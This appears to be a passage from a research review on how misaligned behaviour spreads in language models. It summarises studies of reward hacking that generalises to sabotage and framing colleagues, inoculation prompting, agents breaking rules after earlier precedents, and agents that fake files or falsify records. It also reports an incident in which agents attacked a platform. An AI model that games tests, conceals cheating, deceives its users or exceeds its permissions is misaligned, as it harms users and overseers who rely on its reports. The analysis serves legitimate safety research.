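A common cause could produce the same asymmetry if one kind of training moved the cause more than the other did. Suppose both traits have loadings of 0.8, with opposite signs, and that training for honesty moves the cause by 0.7 while training for narcissism moves it by 0.1 in the opposite direction. Honesty training would then change narcissism by −0.56, and narcissism training would change honesty by −0.08. But narcissism training should then also have had weak effects on every other trait that depends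 on the cause.

The limits of the scale can also create asymmetry. If a model almost never gives spiteful answers, a small push toward spite may not change its score, while an equal push on a trait near the middle of the scale will. The researchers removed the clearest cases from their symmetry test, but milder ones could remain.

The training examples are another likely source, since they never isolated a single trait. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote most of the sample answers, and a model that copies them may pick up more than the intended trait. In a separate test, a Llama model trained on ordinary answers from Qwen3-8B shifted toward Qwen's traits, with a correlation of 0.90. The correlation was 0.71 for answers from GPT-4.1 mini and no better than chance for answers from a Nemotron model.

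Each experiment used only one training run, so some of the asymmetry is probably noise. But noise alone would have made the models disagree with one another, and they agreed at 0.71. Side effects of the training examples could also produce this agreement, because every model trained on the same examples. With reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own answers, the reverse effect was a much better predictor (0.56). That would fit with the examples causing much of the asymmetry, but the two methods differ in other ways too.

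### Spillover without training

A system prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so traits helping one another grow cannot explain the spillover that prompts also produced. The two models tested with prompts agreed at 0.83 on this spillover. Prompting also predicted fine-tuning spillover at 0.58, so much of the spillover from fine-tuning may have the same source as the spillover from prompting.

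That source could be a shared internal cause, such as a persona, or overlapping circuits. It could also be the meaning of the prompt, because a request for narcissism is partly a request for grandiose claims. If mutualism also contributes to the fine-tuning results, the other traits should lag behind the target trait during training.

### Reward hacking that spreads

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that in an Anthropic experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), models that learned to reward hack on coding tasks also began to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. Earlier work had already raised the possibility that milder gaming leads to worse gaming.

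Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They gave it 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by recognizing the test inputs and returning the expected answers. The researchers then measured ten kinds of misbehavior, including whether the model would frame a human colleague to expand its own role.

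Misbehavior rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to. In other runs, the researchers used a technique called inoculation prompting, telling the model during training that reward hacking counted as aligned behavior in this case. The model still learned to cheat, but its misbehavior elsewhere stayed close to that of models that had never cheated.

The spread therefore depends on more than the act of cheating. If cheating directly promoted other faults, permission to cheat should not have prevented them. A persona could explain the difference, because permitted cheating does not suggest a bad character, just as writing insecure code at the user's request does not. The result also counts against the idea that a desire to pass tests is enough to cause broad misbehavior, since both groups learned to pass by cheating. A defender of mutualism could reply that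 permitted and forbidden cheating are different traits, and that only forbidden cheating promotes other faults.

### What permission changes

Permission may also work by reducing how much the model has to change. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, suggest that the prompt brings the model's existing behavior closer to the behavior in the training data. If the prompt already makes the model cheat, training would change its general tendencies less. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that prompts that elicited the bad behavior more strongly before training left less of it afterwards.

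*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) describes a similar method that doesn't use a statement of permission. It steers a model toward the unwanted trait during fine-tuning and removes the steering afterwards. The inoculated and ordinary models may therefore differ in how far training moved a shared cause, as well as in what the cheating implied about their character.

Alternatively, the misbehavior may remain but appear only with prompts like those used in training. Riché and Warncke, in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, warn that researchers can misread their results if they do not control for differences between training and test prompts. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that suppressed behavior returns most strongly with prompts that produce activations similar to those of the training prompt.

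This does not account for the whole effect. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, strong inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three models. Prompts that asked for the bad trait worked better than placebo prompts, and some protection remained when the same prompt was present during testing.

Jose and Stastny also tried giving the model permission to cheat before the coding tasks, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behavior. The model then spoke favorably of reward hacking and approved of its own cheating. But after it learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than models without this preparation, with scores of 0.37–0.55 across runs compared with 0.25–0.36. A model's statements about a behavior are therefore a poor guide to how training on that behavior will change its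 other behavior.

Creating a new link was easier. The researchers trained another copy on documents that said reward hackers prefer to judge actions by their consequences. When this copy learned to cheat, it gave more consequence-based answers to ethical questions. Learning to cheat had no such effect on the original model. An association in training text can thus make learning one behavior change another that was previously unrelated, as the persona account predicts.

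The spread is less consistent in other models. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, ran similar experiments at the UK AI Security Institute on four open models. All four learned to cheat when their prompts described how, but other misbehavior increased unevenly. One Olmo model framed a colleague in 18% of tests and tried to disrupt a monitoring system in 1%. For a GPT-OSS model, the rates were 4% and 18%. A common cause could explain both profiles only if its effects differed between models. Inoculation prompting had no clear benefit. The two teams used different models, tasks and judges, so it is hard to tell why their results differ.

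### When one act leads to the next

Within a single long task, one act can also trigger another. The clearest evidence comes from Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026). *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* tested 13 small open models on lists of ten requests, such as deleting files. In the file-deletion lists, the seventh file was under a legal hold, so deleting it was a violation. The third was either an ordinary file or one whose hold had been lifted, which the model could rightly delete.

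In all 13 models, violations were more common when the third file was a formerly held one than when it was ordinary. The rate rose from 5.5% to 52.9% in the most affected model, but only from zero to 0.3% in the least affected, a difference that could be due to chance.

The researchers then edited the record so that the model appeared to have skipped the third file, and changed nothing else. Affected models became more likely to skip the seventh file too. The same edit had about a fifth as much effect when the third file was ordinary. This is close to the ideal test of a network model, because the researchers changed one act and another changed as a result.

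The earlier act was correct, so a hidden aim to break the rules is an unlikely explanation. When asked before acting, most of the models said that the forbidden deletion was allowed. Writing each item's status beside it removed at least 87% of the effect in every model tested. The models seem to have copied an earlier decision instead of checking whether it still applied. However, this result links two acts of the same kind, so it does not show that cheating leads to concealment.

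*History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) gave 17 larger models invented records of their own past behavior, then had them choose between safe and harmful actions. When the record showed three harmful acts and the prompt was neutral, several leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, never chose a harmful action. When the prompt told them to stay consistent with their past behavior, the same models chose harmful actions in more than 90% of cases. With that instruction and a harmless record, no model chose harmful actions in more than 8% of cases. How strongly one act leads to another can therefore depend heavily on the instructions in the prompt.

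Evidence about concealment is mostly observational. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes agents that could not find a file or figure they needed, noted this in their logs, and still gave a confident answer. Some created a fake file to support the answer. In one case from *DecepEval* (2026), an agent kept defending a conclusion after recognizing it was invalid, apparently because it had already committed to it.

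These cases look like chains, but the original failure could have prompted each false step separately. If each deception made the next much more likely, longer runs should usually contain more deception. *AgentDecept* (2026) found no consistent relationship between run length and deception across nine models. This is weak evidence against chains, because long and short runs may involve different difficulties.

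### A chain of acts or one local aim

Forcing a model to cheat and checking whether it then conceals the cheating can distinguish a network from a common cause with fixed effects, but not from a goal. A model that aims to pass a test has a reason to conceal cheating only after it has cheated, so forcing it to cheat should increase concealment under both the network and goal explanations.

An evaluator therefore has to vary whether concealment would help. Suppose the evaluator adds cheating to the record or leaves it out, and tells the model that a reviewer will or will not read the record. The three explanations might predict these invented rates of concealment:

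| Explanation | Cheated, reviewer | Cheated, no reviewer | Did not cheat, reviewer | Did not cheat, no reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause with fixed effects | 35% | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| Habitual link between acts | 60% | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| Aim to pass | 60% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The word "reviewer" might trigger a habit of concealment, so the evaluator should convey the same fact in several unfamiliar ways. Tian and colleagues varied an earlier act, and Järviniemi and colleagues varied whether misbehavior would work, but they studied different behaviors, so neither experiment provides the results needed for this table.

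In the most elaborate real case, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026 attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation organization METR investigated with help from Redwood Research and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated without authorization and about 700 had joined the attack. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their work.

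Most of this misconduct served one local aim, to get a passing score on tasks that were often impossible. That aim also explains why one act led to another. Some agents that had obtained an answer improperly believed, wrongly, that the scorer would disqualify them if it saw this in their records, so they had a reason to conceal their cheating.

Even so, wanting a passing score for itself does not explain everything each agent did. Some joined experiments that risked their own success to gain information for the group. The attack's purpose was also easy to misjudge from the outside. METR concluded from messages and reasoning records that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, while The Decoder, a technology news site, described the attack as an attempt to steal solutions. METR relied heavily on AI tools to analyze the enormous record and had no comparison group of agents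 that believed nobody would check.

A prompt can strengthen an aim of this kind directly. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 open models office tasks that they could complete only by breaking a rule. Telling the models to keep going until they finished raised the rate at which they broke rules in internal documents from 32.2% to 43.6%. Violations rose in all seven categories, by between 3.3 percentage points for data leaks and 22.3 points for bypassing restrictions. The rise in data leaks could be due to chance. Strengthening one aim can therefore increase many kinds of misbehavior, although by different amounts.

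But violations under the same pressure fell to 8.5% when the user stated the same rules in the instructions. In a sample of violations under pressure, the models cited the user's goal as their reason 83% of the time. This looks more like giving too much weight to the user's instructions than like a hidden goal of finishing every task.
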